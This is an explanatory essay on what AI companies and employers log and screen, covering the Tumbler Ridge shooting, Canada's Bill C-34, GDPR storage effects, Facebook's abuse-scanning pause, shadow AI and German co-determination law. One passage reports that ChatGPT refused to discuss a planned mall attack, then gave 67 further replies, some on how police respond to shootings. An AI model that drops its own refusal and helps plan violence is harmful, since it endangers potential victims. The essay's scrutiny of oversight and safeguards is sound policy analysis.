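On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then committed suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. An automated system had flagged messages that referred to gun violence, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police but decided against it because the messages did not meet the company's standard, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others."

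OpenAI told the police about the account only after the attack. When this became public, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned company leaders to Ottawa, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened to legislate. It is uncertain whether an earlier report would have prevented the shooting. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, notes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew the shooter and had made several mental-health calls to the home. They had also seized firearms from the household, which the lawful owner later petitioned to get back.

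OpenAI was blamed for failing to act on messages it had flagged. If it had never screened them, there would have been no flag for journalists to discover and no staff discussion to criticize. The theory of strategic ignorance suggests that a company in that position might respond cynically by screening less, or by letting software ban accounts without showing the messages to anyone.

OpenAI moved in the other direction. It told ministers that it would have reported the messages under its new protocols, and it promised to set up points of contact with Canadian police, according to *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026). In early March, Solomon obtained further assurances from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Diab lists a direct line to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, work with privacy, mental-health and police experts to identify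 high-risk cases, and a review of past cases to see whether any should now go to the police.

These commitments provide for more human review and reporting, but they are weaker evidence about logging. OpenAI can re-examine old cases only if it has kept some record of them, and the published commitments don't include longer retention or the number of chats the company screens. Outsiders also have to rely largely on OpenAI's word that it has carried out the commitments.

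OpenAI also faced outside pressure not to cut back on screening. Ministers were threatening a new law, and less screening would have strengthened their case. The company also faces 41 lawsuits over the shooting, according to *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT* (McIntyre, 2026). The widower of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the shooter plan the attack and that OpenAI failed to warn the police. Less screening would be no defense to the first allegation and might look negligent.

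The stored chats are now evidence in that case. Excerpts unsealed by a California court in December 2026 show the shooter asking in December 2024 for stories about torturing and killing fictional characters, and by May 2025 discussing an attack on a shopping mall in Edmonton. ChatGPT refused to discuss the mall and said it was ending the conversation. When the shooter persisted, it produced 67 more replies in the same thread, including some about how the police might respond to a shooting. No court has tested the allegations.

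Metadata could have shown that the conversation continued after the refusal, but the families' lawyers needed the content to argue that the replies were dangerous. Investigators would need the same text to find out why the safeguard failed. OpenAI's lawyers have reason to wish the company had kept less of it, but there is no public sign so far that OpenAI keeps consumer chats for less time as a result.

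The case therefore counts against a simple version of the theory, in which a company that is blamed for knowing something stops looking. But it is a single case, and it is unusual because OpenAI is among the most closely watched companies in the world and eight people had died. A small deployer whose agent mishandles some medical records may not expect a summons from a minister or a newspaper investigation, and could find it much easier to stay ignorant.

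### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, or Bill C-34, which would cover AI chatbots as well as social media, on June 10, 2026. As introduced, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to publish guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP that someone may be about to kill or seriously injure another person. It would not require chatbot companies to report violent threats to the police.

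Several other provisions would affect what companies look for and record.

| Subject | What the bill would require of chatbot companies | Possible effect on AI logs |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for harmful content | No general duty to search proactively | Little direct effect |
| Threats and suicidal statements | Interrupt the chat at once and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available | More automatic screening, with no stated duty to store the chat |
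| Proof of compliance | Keep all records needed to determine whether the company is meeting its duties | Probably more records of interventions, though how much content is unclear |
| Police notifications | Disclose any criteria for notifying the police, and how often and in what circumstances it did so | More records of decisions to report |

The third row is the most important for investigators. To show that its crisis measures work, a company might need to record that a user made a threat and that the chatbot interrupted the conversation, though metadata alone may be enough. The bill would also require social media companies to preserve certain violent content for a year after removing it, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The chatbot provisions do not include a similar requirement.

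The disclosure rules resemble a proposal from Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor, who told BetaKit that the case showed a need for "greater transparency" about companies' standards. A company would have to tell the regulator its criteria for notifying the police, "if any". It could comply by disclosing that it had none, but the regulator and the public would then know. The public version of its plan would omit the circumstances of individual notifications.

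The bill would not cover most of the AI agents that businesses use, such as one that handles a single company's office mail. It applies to chatbots that the public in Canada can use and that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and normally only to those with more than a certain number of users. ChatGPT would probably qualify.

Bill C-34 is not yet law. The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of November 16 (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). They were still under way at the start of December, when Marc Miller, the minister responsible, defended the bill before the committee (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*). MediaPolicy.ca expects the text to change (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026), so the committee could still add a duty to report. The government could perhaps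 also create one later, because the bill lets it prescribe further measures for dealing with users who threaten to harm someone.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants to go further and change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. Fraser's office replied that the criminal law already applies to technology companies (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety*). Diab told The Canadian Press that the existing offences and Bill C-34 would be enough.

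### The case against a duty to report threats

Critics of mandatory reporting expect companies to look at too much, which is the opposite of strategic ignorance. Diab argues that a legal duty to report would give AI companies a strong incentive to report anything doubtful. Doctors find it hard to judge which patients are dangerous even when they know the patient's history, and an AI company usually has only the text of the chat. The police could receive many reports about harmless people who use chatbots to help write crime novels, role-play violent games or vent about their lives.

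An example with invented figures shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose a report costs a company $50 in staff time, and failing to report a real attacker would cost it $10 million in fines and damages. The company would save money by reporting any flagged chat with more than a 1 in 200,000 chance of leading to an attack. Almost every report would then be a false alarm. The company's accounts would not include the harm to the people reported or the time police spent on them.

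Some commentators suggest sending the reports to an independent agency with trained threat assessors, much as Canadian banks report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency. Diab accepts that this could reduce over-reporting to the police but objects that companies would still have to scan private conversations continuously. Geist makes a similar point in an article summarized in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), warning that liability for not reporting chats would encourage "heightened corporate surveillance." People, including those who use chatbots to work through violent or suicidal thoughts, might also stop confiding in them.

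Taylor Owen, who directs a technology policy center at McGill University, replies that the monitoring is "already happening, in the absence of regulation", and that outsiders don't know how companies use what they find (Osman). OpenAI's flag in June 2025 supports this. If a company already screens its users' chats, a reporting duty would mainly change what happens after the software flags a message. The surveillance objection is stronger for companies that would otherwise not screen chats.

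The critics' prediction and the theory of strategic ignorance are compatible because one concerns reporting and the other screening. Once the company in the example has flagged a chat, it gains by reporting it. But if the duty covered only threats that the company had noticed, the company could avoid both the $50 and the $10 million by not screening. Its choice would depend on whether the law, the courts or the public also punished companies for not screening. Meta still searches Facebook for abuse material despite having a reporting duty of this kind, and OpenAI had reasons to screen before anyone proposed a reporting duty in Canada.

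Bill C-34 would make it hard for a chatbot company to avoid screening conversations. The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that companies would have to monitor every conversation to interrupt the dangerous ones. The bill states that nothing in it requires a proactive search for harmful content, but it is hard to see how software could interrupt a threat it had not detected. If Parliament added a binding duty to report, companies would therefore be more likely to over-report than to deliberately avoid learning of threats, at least the large companies the bill covers.

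Even then, screening might leave no record. Software could detect a threat, direct the user to a crisis line and discard the text before any employee read it. The company might then argue that it never knew of the threat. Lawmakers who wanted a reporting duty to apply would have to count detection by a company's software as knowledge and specify how long the company must keep the conversation.

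## Whether privacy law has reduced what firms record

Privacy law can lead a company to keep fewer records simply by making data more expensive to keep, even if the company has no wish to stay ignorant. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024, revised February 2026), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues estimate that European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms two years after the GDPR took effect. This is the best available evidence that the law changed how much firms keep, but it measures gigabytes of data, and logs are only one of the many things a firm can store.

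### European and American cloud customers

One of the largest cloud-computing companies, unnamed in the paper, supplied records of its customers' usage from 2015 to 2021. The records show how much data each firm stored every month and how much processing it bought, but not what the data contained.

Firms were changing their use of the cloud for many reasons besides the law, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The researchers instead used difference-in-differences, in which a similar group that the law did not affect shows what would probably have happened without it. They compared about 16,000 firms that used only European data centers with about 16,000 that used only American ones, adjusting for industry and earlier cloud use. They left out multinationals because the GDPR might apply to only some of their data.

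Suppose that a European firm and an American firm each stored 100 terabytes before the GDPR (these figures are invented). Two years later, the American firm stores 150 terabytes and the European firm 116. The European firm's storage has grown, yet it is 23% smaller than it would have been if it had grown as fast as the American firm's. The researchers measure such gaps in logarithms, which makes it easier to compare firms of different sizes:

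[log(116) − log(100)] − [log(150) − log(100)] = −0.257.

This matches the study's main estimate for storage. Demirer and colleagues report −0.257 as a fall of 25.7%, a common approximation, but the exact conversion is the 23% in the example. As they acknowledge, the result doesn't show that European firms deleted anything. Storage may have grown on both sides of the Atlantic, but more slowly in Europe.

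The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the GDPR. The amount they stored had moved in parallel for the two years before it, which supports that assumption. A gap then opened, reaching about 13% in the first year and 26% in the second. The gap seems to have been wider in countries whose regulators had a reputation for strictness, as one would expect if the law was the cause, but this difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

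Firms also bought 15% less processing than their American counterparts. Demirer and colleagues infer that the firms got rid of more than unused data, since deleting unused data would hardly have reduced their need for processing.

### A 22% surcharge on data

To estimate what the GDPR cost firms, the researchers modeled how firms combine stored data with processing. Firms use more processing per stored gigabyte when data becomes more expensive, but price changes before the GDPR showed that this response is weak. In the software industry, a 10% rise in the price of data relative to processing led firms to use only about 4% more processing per gigabyte. After the GDPR, European firms shifted further toward processing than prices could explain. On average, a 22% rise in the price of data would have produced the same extra shift, so the GDPR in effect made storing data 22% more expensive. NBER's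 *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements* (2024), which summarizes the paper's first version, gave a figure of around 20%.

| Industry | Change in storage after two years | Change in processing after two years | Equivalent rise in the cost of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | −25% | −15% | 28% |
| Services | −18% | −10% | 20% |
| Manufacturing | −40% | −32% | 15% |

Manufacturers reduced their storage most but have the smallest estimated surcharge, because the surcharge is inferred from the balance between data and processing, and manufacturers cut both by similar amounts. If the GDPR also made processing more expensive, the estimates are too low.

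The firm in the earlier worked example spent $20,000 a year on running its logs. Without reporting or litigation costs, it would keep logging as long as privacy compliance cost less than $10,000. The 22% surcharge, applied to the whole $20,000, would add $4,400, so the firm would still keep logging.

But the 22% covers only costs that grow with the amount of data, such as answering access requests. It leaves out fixed costs, such as hiring a data protection officer or paying a lawyer to approve the logging system, which could easily exceed the remaining $5,600. The surcharge is also an average across everything a firm stores, including machine and product data that the GDPR doesn't cover, so it is probably higher for a log full of employees' messages.

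The rise in costs may partly reflect fear of heavy fines, because a firm that overestimates its chance of one will store less data, just as a firm with high compliance costs will. Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 published GDPR fines and found that a quarter were below €2,000. They also found that costs rose less for larger firms, which fits the International Center for Law & Economics' prediction that large platforms would absorb the costs of privacy law more easily than small deployers.

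The GDPR raised firms' production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of what they spend on production. A firm that badly wanted an AI log could usually have afforded one. Firms are more likely to give up records that nobody there values much until an incident occurs.

### What kind of data was missing?

The cloud company's records do not separate security logs from customer lists, photographs or old invoices. A firm whose logs made up 10% of its data could have kept all or none of them and still stored 26% less than a comparable American firm. The GDPR's security and accountability duties gave firms some reason to keep access logs, but not old marketing data.

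The fall in processing doesn't show whether firms cut logs. Firms evidently cut some data they had been using, but storage fell more than processing, so they may also have cut data they seldom used. Many logs are seldom used, because a firm may store them for months and search them only after something goes wrong. But security software continuously processes other logs.

Some of the data could have moved somewhere the researchers couldn't see, but the results were similar for firms that used no other cloud company and for start-ups, which seldom own servers. European firms were also less likely than American ones to leave the cloud after the GDPR. These findings make it unlikely that firms simply moved their files to another cloud or to computers in their own offices. They are less informative about records held by a firm's software suppliers, where a deployer's AI logs may be.

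The study also has no data on security incidents, so it can't show whether the data firms didn't store would have helped anyone detect one. A firm that stored fewer customer records may have suffered less harm when attackers got in. The main analysis stops in March 2020, before companies began using AI agents and before the AI Act existed.

### Facebook's scanning pause

A change in European law shows more directly what happens when privacy rules restrict detection. Messaging companies had been voluntarily scanning users' messages for child sexual abuse material, for example by comparing images with digital fingerprints of known material. On December 21, 2020, a new definition in EU telecommunications law brought services such as Facebook Messenger under the ePrivacy Directive, an older set of confidentiality rules. Facebook then stopped scanning in the EU. According to Mondaq's *Facebook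 suspends detection of child abuse content*, the directive's rules forbid a service to process the content of messages even to detect such abuse.

Facebook had official support for its reading of the law. In October, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had warned that without new legislation providers would "not be able to continue", according to Bangladesh Post's *Facebook child abuse detection hit by new EU rules*. But ECPAT's *When will Facebook resume its measures* (2021) reports that Microsoft and Google decided the change had no meaningful effect on their scanning and carried on. LinkedIn, Roblox and Yubo also said they would continue.

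The reports go to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Companies have to report only what they find, so a company that stops scanning has little to report. NCMEC (2022) says reports concerning the EU fell by 46% in the first three weeks and by 58% over 18 weeks.

The annual totals allow a rough version of Demirer and colleagues' comparison. Reports passed to EU countries fell from about 1.05 million in 2020 to 556,000 in 2021, while reports for the rest of the world rose by about 39%. If the EU's reports had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 1.46 million in 2021. NCMEC was campaigning for an exemption from the rules and acknowledges that other factors may have affected the numbers. But the pause was very probably the main cause, because the fall was so sudden and so unlike the trend elsewhere.

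EU lawmakers agreed on a temporary exemption in April 2021, and it took effect on August 2. Reports kept declining through 2021, according to Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *Voluntary Detection by Online Platforms*, and in October the child protection network ECPAT was still asking when Facebook would resume scanning. In February, Facebook had complained in its *Position on the draft Interim CSAM derogation* (2021) of "several material issues" in the draft that affected its ability to scan lawfully. Monitoring may therefore take much longer to restart under a conditional legal permission than to stop under a prohibition.

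### The second lapse, in 2026

Lawmakers extended the exemption in 2024, but on March 26, 2026, the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against a further extension, with 92 abstentions, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exemption expired on April 3. Germany's federal police had warned of a drastic fall in reports.

Reports did not collapse this time. In *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026), a German digital rights site reported in June that the police were still receiving more than 10,000 a month. The number had fallen slightly, but it had often fluctuated before, and the police said they had so far found no concrete link to the lapse. Only a little over half of the reports involved anything criminal, which is one reason privacy advocates object to the scanning.

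The large companies had carried on scanning. In the joint statement *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety*, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue voluntary action. Meister reports that they relied on other legal grounds, such as the Digital Services Act and their own terms of service. The German figures cover less than three months and can't show whether smaller services stopped scanning.

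Meta thus responded in opposite ways when the exemption was missing in 2020 and when it expired in 2026. The Digital Services Act, which did not exist during the first gap, may have given its lawyers a better argument. Meta had also seen how much criticism its first pause attracted, and it had less to scan, because in December 2023 it began encrypting Facebook messages so that only the sender and recipient could read them. NCMEC told US senators that this encryption was the "likeliest factor" in a worldwide fall from 36.2 million reported incidents in 2023 to 29.2 million in 2024, according to NZ Herald. No privacy law required Meta to encrypt the messages, so a company's product decisions can reduce what it sees at least as much as a legal restriction can.

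EU governments approved a new exemption in July, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). It runs from July 31, 2026, to April 3, 2028, and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. In the European Parliament, 314 members voted to reject it and 276 to keep it, but rejection at that stage required 360 votes, according to *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) by the privacy group EDRi.

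The first lapse supports the central claim of the Telemetry Paradox, that doubt about privacy law can stop a company from monitoring even when it says it wants to continue. *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026), by the IWF, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, argues that without the exemption the law does not explicitly prohibit detection but leaves companies unsure whether it is lawful. The second lapse shows that such doubt does not always stop companies from monitoring, at least those with large legal departments and a strong public reason to continue.

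AI logs differ from these scans in two ways. First, the ePrivacy rules ban examining messages between people, with exceptions, whereas the GDPR accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data. A company that logs its own agent's tool calls is therefore in a stronger legal position than Facebook was in 2020. Second, the scans were a form of screening, so a company could resume them at any time and catch new images, but it could not recreate a log it had never stored.

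### Missing data on race

Privacy rules can also keep an organization from answering a question it wants to answer. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (King, Ho and colleagues, 2023) examines what happened when President Biden ordered US federal agencies in 2021 to assess whether their programs treated racial groups fairly. The agencies broadly agreed that this was important, and few people objected in principle on privacy grounds. But major agencies did not collect data on race, and the Privacy Act of 1974 could prevent them from linking their files to another agency's data. The Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits the information agencies may request from the public, was another obstacle. Until 2022, the Department of Agriculture recorded people's race by "visual observation" if they had not stated it.

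The agencies were trying to find out, so this mechanism differs from strategic ignorance. Unlike in the Facebook case, no one had to stop doing anything. The rules had kept the information out of the files for decades, and the gap became a problem only when someone asked a new question.

An AI log could have the same weakness. An employer's log might record every score a hiring tool gave and the reasons for it, but omit applicants' race and sex to protect their privacy. An investigator could use that log to explain why one applicant scored badly, but not to check whether the tool favored men. The log would not be enough for the bias audit New York City requires.

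The comparison is limited because the Privacy Act governs federal agencies, not companies, and the Paperwork Reduction Act exists mainly to save the public time. The study documents obstacles but can't show how many assessments agencies would have completed without them. It is better evidence that rules can block the collection of a particular kind of data than that they reduce record-keeping in general.

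### Lack of skill or money

Many firms may keep poor logs for reasons unrelated to privacy law. Useful logs require someone to decide which events matter, connect records from different systems and check the alerts. A small company may have nobody who can do this, and may not discover that its logs are inadequate until it needs them.

The International Center for Law & Economics cites 27 Singapore enforcement cases in which poor logging and monitoring were common failings. These cases fit this explanation because the organizations had a legal reason to record more and still failed to. This weakens the center's broader argument that legal uncertainty is a major cause of poor monitoring.

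But the cases are weak evidence about firms in general. The sample of 27 is small, and a regulator had already singled these organizations out, which is often a sign of a serious problem. A list of failed controls also doesn't show why each one failed. A company that couldn't afford logging software and one whose managers preferred not to know would both be listed as having inadequate logs.

Lack of skill may also make the effect of privacy law worse. Demirer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers cut their storage so sharply partly because they had less sophisticated data systems. A firm that can't identify the personal data it no longer needs may find it easier to store less of everything, including security logs. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, but if it is right, guidance on which logs to keep could preserve more of them than a looser law would. The CNIL's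 recommendation on access logs gives such guidance, though it came three years after the GDPR took effect.

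## Where AI use goes when the approved tools are logged or restricted

Employees also affect how complete a company's AI logs are. If a company records every prompt sent through its approved assistant, an employee can use a free chatbot on a phone instead, and those prompts won't appear in the company's log. This is shadow AI, a form of shadow IT, which is technology people use for work without their employer's approval or oversight. If logging drives enough employees to such tools, the company could end up knowing less about how they use AI than it would with less logging.

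### Why employees bypass approved systems

Employees may avoid the approved tools because none of them does the job, because they are slower or worse than the alternatives, or because the company monitors how people use them. Only those avoiding the monitoring would be likely to come back if the company stopped logging.

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analyzed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational in the US and UK. All of them knew they handled important information, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. They mostly broke security rules when the rules got in the way of their work. Forty-seven said following security procedures slowed them down, 38 had found their own solutions because IT support or access was slow, and 53 said security measures had blocked a task. One employee had learned to ask outside contacts to change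 a file's extension so that the company's systems would let it in.

These complaints are about missing or inferior tools. Kirlappos and colleagues do not report a wish to avoid being watched as a cause. However, the interviewers asked how security affected people's work, not whether they minded being monitored. The company's security chief had encouraged staff to take part, and employees with something to hide had little reason to volunteer, even with a promise of anonymity. The study also covers only one company, years before chatbots were common at work.

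In the same study, thirteen participants described people using colleagues' accounts because their own access took too long to arrange. One new team member got access about four months after joining, shortly before leaving. An investigator might find this harder to deal with than a missing log, because the activity would be logged under the wrong person's name. The same could happen if a team shared one employee's account with an AI agent.

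*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Some worked at companies that banned generative AI, and felt they would be slower without it. Three used it anyway on their personal laptops but kept it off company devices, one of them to "save myself". The ban had left them without an approved tool, and they seem to have chosen which computer to use out of fear of getting caught. If so, monitoring affected where they used AI more than whether they used it. Another participant, who sometimes managed colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to unapproved use because the work seemed to improve.

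### What the surveys measured

University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the most comprehensive survey of the subject, covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Of the more than 32,000 workers in the sample, 58% said they intentionally used AI at work and about a third used it weekly or daily, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

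*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, lists the survey's main results on hidden and policy-breaking use. The table's last column covers whether the employer could still have a record of that use.

| What employees reported | Share | Could the employer still have a log? |
|---|---|---|
| Using free public AI tools | 70% | Usually not of the content, though browser or network records might show the visit |
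| Using tools the employer provided | 42% | Yes |
| Using AI in ways that broke the employer's policies | 44% | Yes, if they used an approved tool |
| Avoiding revealing when they had used AI | 61% | Yes, if they used an approved tool |

The first two figures add up to more than 100%, so some employees must use both kinds of tool. The 70% figure comes closest to measuring shadow AI, but it is probably too high because some employers allow public chatbots or have no rule about them.

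The 61% who avoided revealing their use of AI did not necessarily avoid logged tools. An employee who drafts a report with the company's own fully logged assistant and doesn't tell the manager would fit that description. Such employees may want credit for the work or fear looking lazy. HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?* (2025) gives a different figure from the same survey, 57%, for employees who conceal how they use AI. Both figures mainly concern what people tell their colleagues and managers.

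Microsoft and IBM report similar patterns, but both benefit if employers worry about shadow AI, because Microsoft sells an approved alternative and IBM sells security services. In a 2024 study of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools, and 52% were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. IBM reported in 2025 that one in five organizations had suffered a breach because of shadow AI, and that breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organizations with a lot of it. The extra cost may also reflect generally poor security at those organizations.

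*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a review of the risks to critical infrastructure, adds that unapproved AI applications often stay in use for long periods, and cites Australian evidence of elevated risk in regulated sectors. Strict monitoring could explain the elevated risk if it drives people away from approved tools, but regulated organizations also tend to have more sensitive data and fewer approved tools.

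None of these surveys compares employees whose AI tools are logged with employees whose tools are not, so they can't show how much shadow AI is due to logging. A company could find out by storing prompts from some departments but not others, telling staff whether their prompts are stored, and comparing how much traffic each department sends to public chatbots.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's employees make 900 AI requests a week through an approved assistant that records only metadata. The company starts storing the full text, and employees move 200 of those requests to private accounts. The company now has the content of 700 requests but has lost even the metadata of the other 200. That would be a good exchange for most investigations, unless the 200 included the requests that employees most wanted to hide, such as those containing confidential source code. In 2023, Samsung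 banned generative AI for its staff after finding that employees had uploaded such code to a public chatbot.

Employees can also have good reasons to avoid being logged. An employer could use metadata from an AI assistant to time people's breaks, much as Amazon's French warehouses did with scanner data. If a company promised not to use its AI logs to assess staff, and staff believed the promise, fewer of them might therefore switch to private accounts.

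### The Hamburg ruling on private accounts

In Germany, an employer can gain a legal advantage when its employees use accounts it cannot see. Many German workplaces have a works council, a body that represents the employees. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, the works council has a right of co-determination over the use of technical equipment "designed to monitor" employees' behavior or performance. This means the employer can't use such equipment without the council's consent or a decision by a conciliation committee.

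German courts have read that provision broadly. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom, explains that the provision covers any equipment objectively capable of monitoring employees, whether or not the employer intends to use it that way. An AI assistant that stores each employee's prompts would normally be covered even if managers promised never to read them.

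In January 2024, the Hamburg labor court considered a case about an employer whose published guidelines allowed staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools through a web browser. Use was voluntary, and staff who wanted the tools had to open private accounts at their own expense. The group works council asked the court for an interim injunction to make the employer withdraw the guidelines and prohibit ChatGPT.

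The court refused. It assumed that OpenAI recorded information about how employees worked, but the employer had no access to it. The employer therefore did not know who was using ChatGPT, when, for how long or for what purpose, according to Employment Law Worldview. The guidelines also required staff to label work they produced with AI, but the court did not count this as technical monitoring because the employees applied the labels themselves.

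Web browsers keep a history of the sites people visit, so the employer could perhaps have learned that someone had visited ChatGPT, but not what they had asked. According to *Germany*, an article by Schulke and Papke for the law firm Littler, the court thought these browser records might count as monitoring equipment. But the employer and the works council had already made an agreement about browsers, so the council had exercised its right.

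The works council also argued that the guidelines governed employees' conduct at work and that AI might harm their health. The court replied that the guidelines concerned how people did their jobs, which is not subject to co-determination, and that nobody had shown a specific danger to health. It noted that employers must still inform and consult works councils about planned AI use, but a works council can't use those rights to block the plan.

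Leaving staff to use private accounts could benefit an employer considerably, because it may avoid both a delay and the risk that a court suspends its system. GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025) reports that negotiations with works councils over IT systems typically take months. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) warns that a works council the employer has bypassed can ask a court to suspend the system.

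The HR Policy Association (2024), an employers' group, told employers they could use generative AI in Germany without co-determination "as long as they don't monitor it". Its conditions included private accounts, no monitoring of network traffic and no contract with OpenAI for log data. An employer that follows this advice gives up most of the records it would need to investigate an incident. We found no sign that the Hamburg employer chose private accounts to avoid co-determination.

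The ruling is about labor law, not privacy law in the strict sense. An employer needs the works council's consent before it introduces the system, and so before it holds any data. Loosening the GDPR's storage limits would not remove that requirement.

### How far the ruling reaches

The court decided the case in urgent proceedings, and the employer's case was easier because use was voluntary, employees paid for their own accounts, and an agreement on browsers already existed. Schulke and Papke, whose firm obtained the ruling, say that company accounts would require a different assessment. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) cites Microsoft's Copilot, which is usually built into the company's office software and lets the employer monitor its use. Most approved AI assistants are more like Copilot than the private accounts in Hamburg.

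The reasoning is also in tension with earlier decisions. Germany's Federal Labor Court had held in 2004 that co-determination can apply even if the employer has no access to the recorded data. It had also ruled that an employer doesn't automatically escape the works council's right by leaving the data processing to another company. A higher court could distinguish those cases because the Hamburg employees chose the service and opened the accounts themselves, but it could also decide that the Hamburg ruling was wrong.

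A later decision by the Federal Labor Court suggests that an employer can't avoid co-determination just by storing no content. In Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 16/23* (2024), a local works council objected to headsets that staff used to talk to one another. According to Loschelder (2024), the system could not record speech, and employees took a different headset from a shared pool each day. The court still treated the headsets as a matter for co-determination. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, the local council lost only because the right to co-determination belonged to the company's general works council. The decision does not directly contradict the one in Hamburg, because the headsets belonged to the employer.

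No later court decision appears to have adopted the Hamburg reasoning for AI tools. In February 2026, Gehrmann and colleagues still treated the reasoning as good law, but they cited only the Hamburg decision for it. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a paper by the textile employers' association Südwesttextil, presents the ruling as an exception and says that AI systems regularly require co-determination. In July 2026, Covington likewise advised employers to reach an agreement before introducing any AI capable of monitoring. It also expects the law to change, because Germany's governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI.

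The University of Hamburg is a clearer example of an employer avoiding co-determination by keeping no records. In April 2024, it opened its own version of ChatGPT to all staff. Staff use it through one central university account instead of their own OpenAI accounts, and the university says it stores no login data, usage data or prompts. It did not involve its staff council, the public-sector equivalent of a works council, on the ground that nobody could use the system to monitor employees. The university also presented the design as a way to protect users' privacy, so avoiding negotiations may not have been its motive. If someone misused the system, the university would have no log to identify them.

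Employers may be able to satisfy the law in less drastic ways. A Berlin administrative court held in 2019 that a public employer did not necessarily need its staff council's consent just because a system produced technical log data, unless there were concrete signs that managers might misuse the data. Works councils also have less power over how long an employer keeps its logs than over whether it introduces the system. They often ask for deletion deadlines in their agreements, but according to Gehrmann and colleagues, a regional labor court in Hesse decided in December 2024 that they can't use their co-determination right over such systems to insist on data protection rules. An employer could still accept a short deletion deadline to get an agreement sooner.

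### Companies that run their own models

Whole organizations can also move away from tools that store their prompts, for example by downloading an open-weight model and running it on computers they control. Forlini reported in October that more companies became interested in this option after Anthropic introduced its 30-day storage rule in June 2026. Some executives call the goal "sovereign AI", meaning that a company controls its own AI, sometimes including the chips and cloud systems it runs on.

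A move of this kind affects the records differently from an employee's move to a private account.

| Where the AI use takes place | What the company can record | What the AI provider can record |
|---|---|---|
| Company account, with storage by the provider | Whatever it sets up, plus any logs the provider shares | Content and metadata |
| Company account with zero data retention | Whatever it sets up | Little or no content after processing |
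| Employee's private account | At most, browser or network metadata | Content and metadata, under the employee's own account |
| Open-weight model on the company's own computers | Potentially everything, including the model's reasoning | Nothing |

An employee who leaves an approved tool for a private chatbot can therefore create a record that would not otherwise exist. If the company had zero data retention, its provider would not have stored the prompt, but OpenAI normally stores chats from consumer accounts until the user deletes them. The employer can't see that record, but a court might be able to obtain it.

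When a company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer sees none of the activity. The developer can't screen requests as they arrive or compare them with those from other customers, so misuse divided among several companies would be harder to detect. The company itself could learn more than before, because it could store the model's reasoning, which a provider may not share, and keep logs for as long as the law allows without depending on a provider's retention policy.

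Companies that bring AI in-house may not keep good logs of its use. Rob Gregory, security chief of the cybersecurity advisory company Optiv, told Forlini that these companies are "trading control for responsibility". They need more technical expertise, and they may give up some of the newest capabilities in areas such as coding and financial analysis. A company that struggles to run the model may not have staff to spare for a good logging system, and one that moved in-house because it feared leaks may decide to store as little as possible.

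Forlini's evidence mostly shows interest in switching, not how many companies have done it. Brooke Hopkins, who founded the voice AI company Coval, said data sovereignty was "something we're talking a lot about". The article doesn't say how many companies have switched, or how many of those keep detailed logs. Optiv advises businesses on security, so it may benefit if more of them take on the work themselves.

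Companies had other reasons for their interest besides storage. Executives worried about their trade secrets, and recent break-ins by AI models had heightened fears that a model might publish a business's data. Companies also wanted to depend less on a few suppliers, and some may expect to save money. Anthropic's storage rule was a company policy, not a privacy law, and many of these reasons would remain if Anthropic dropped it.

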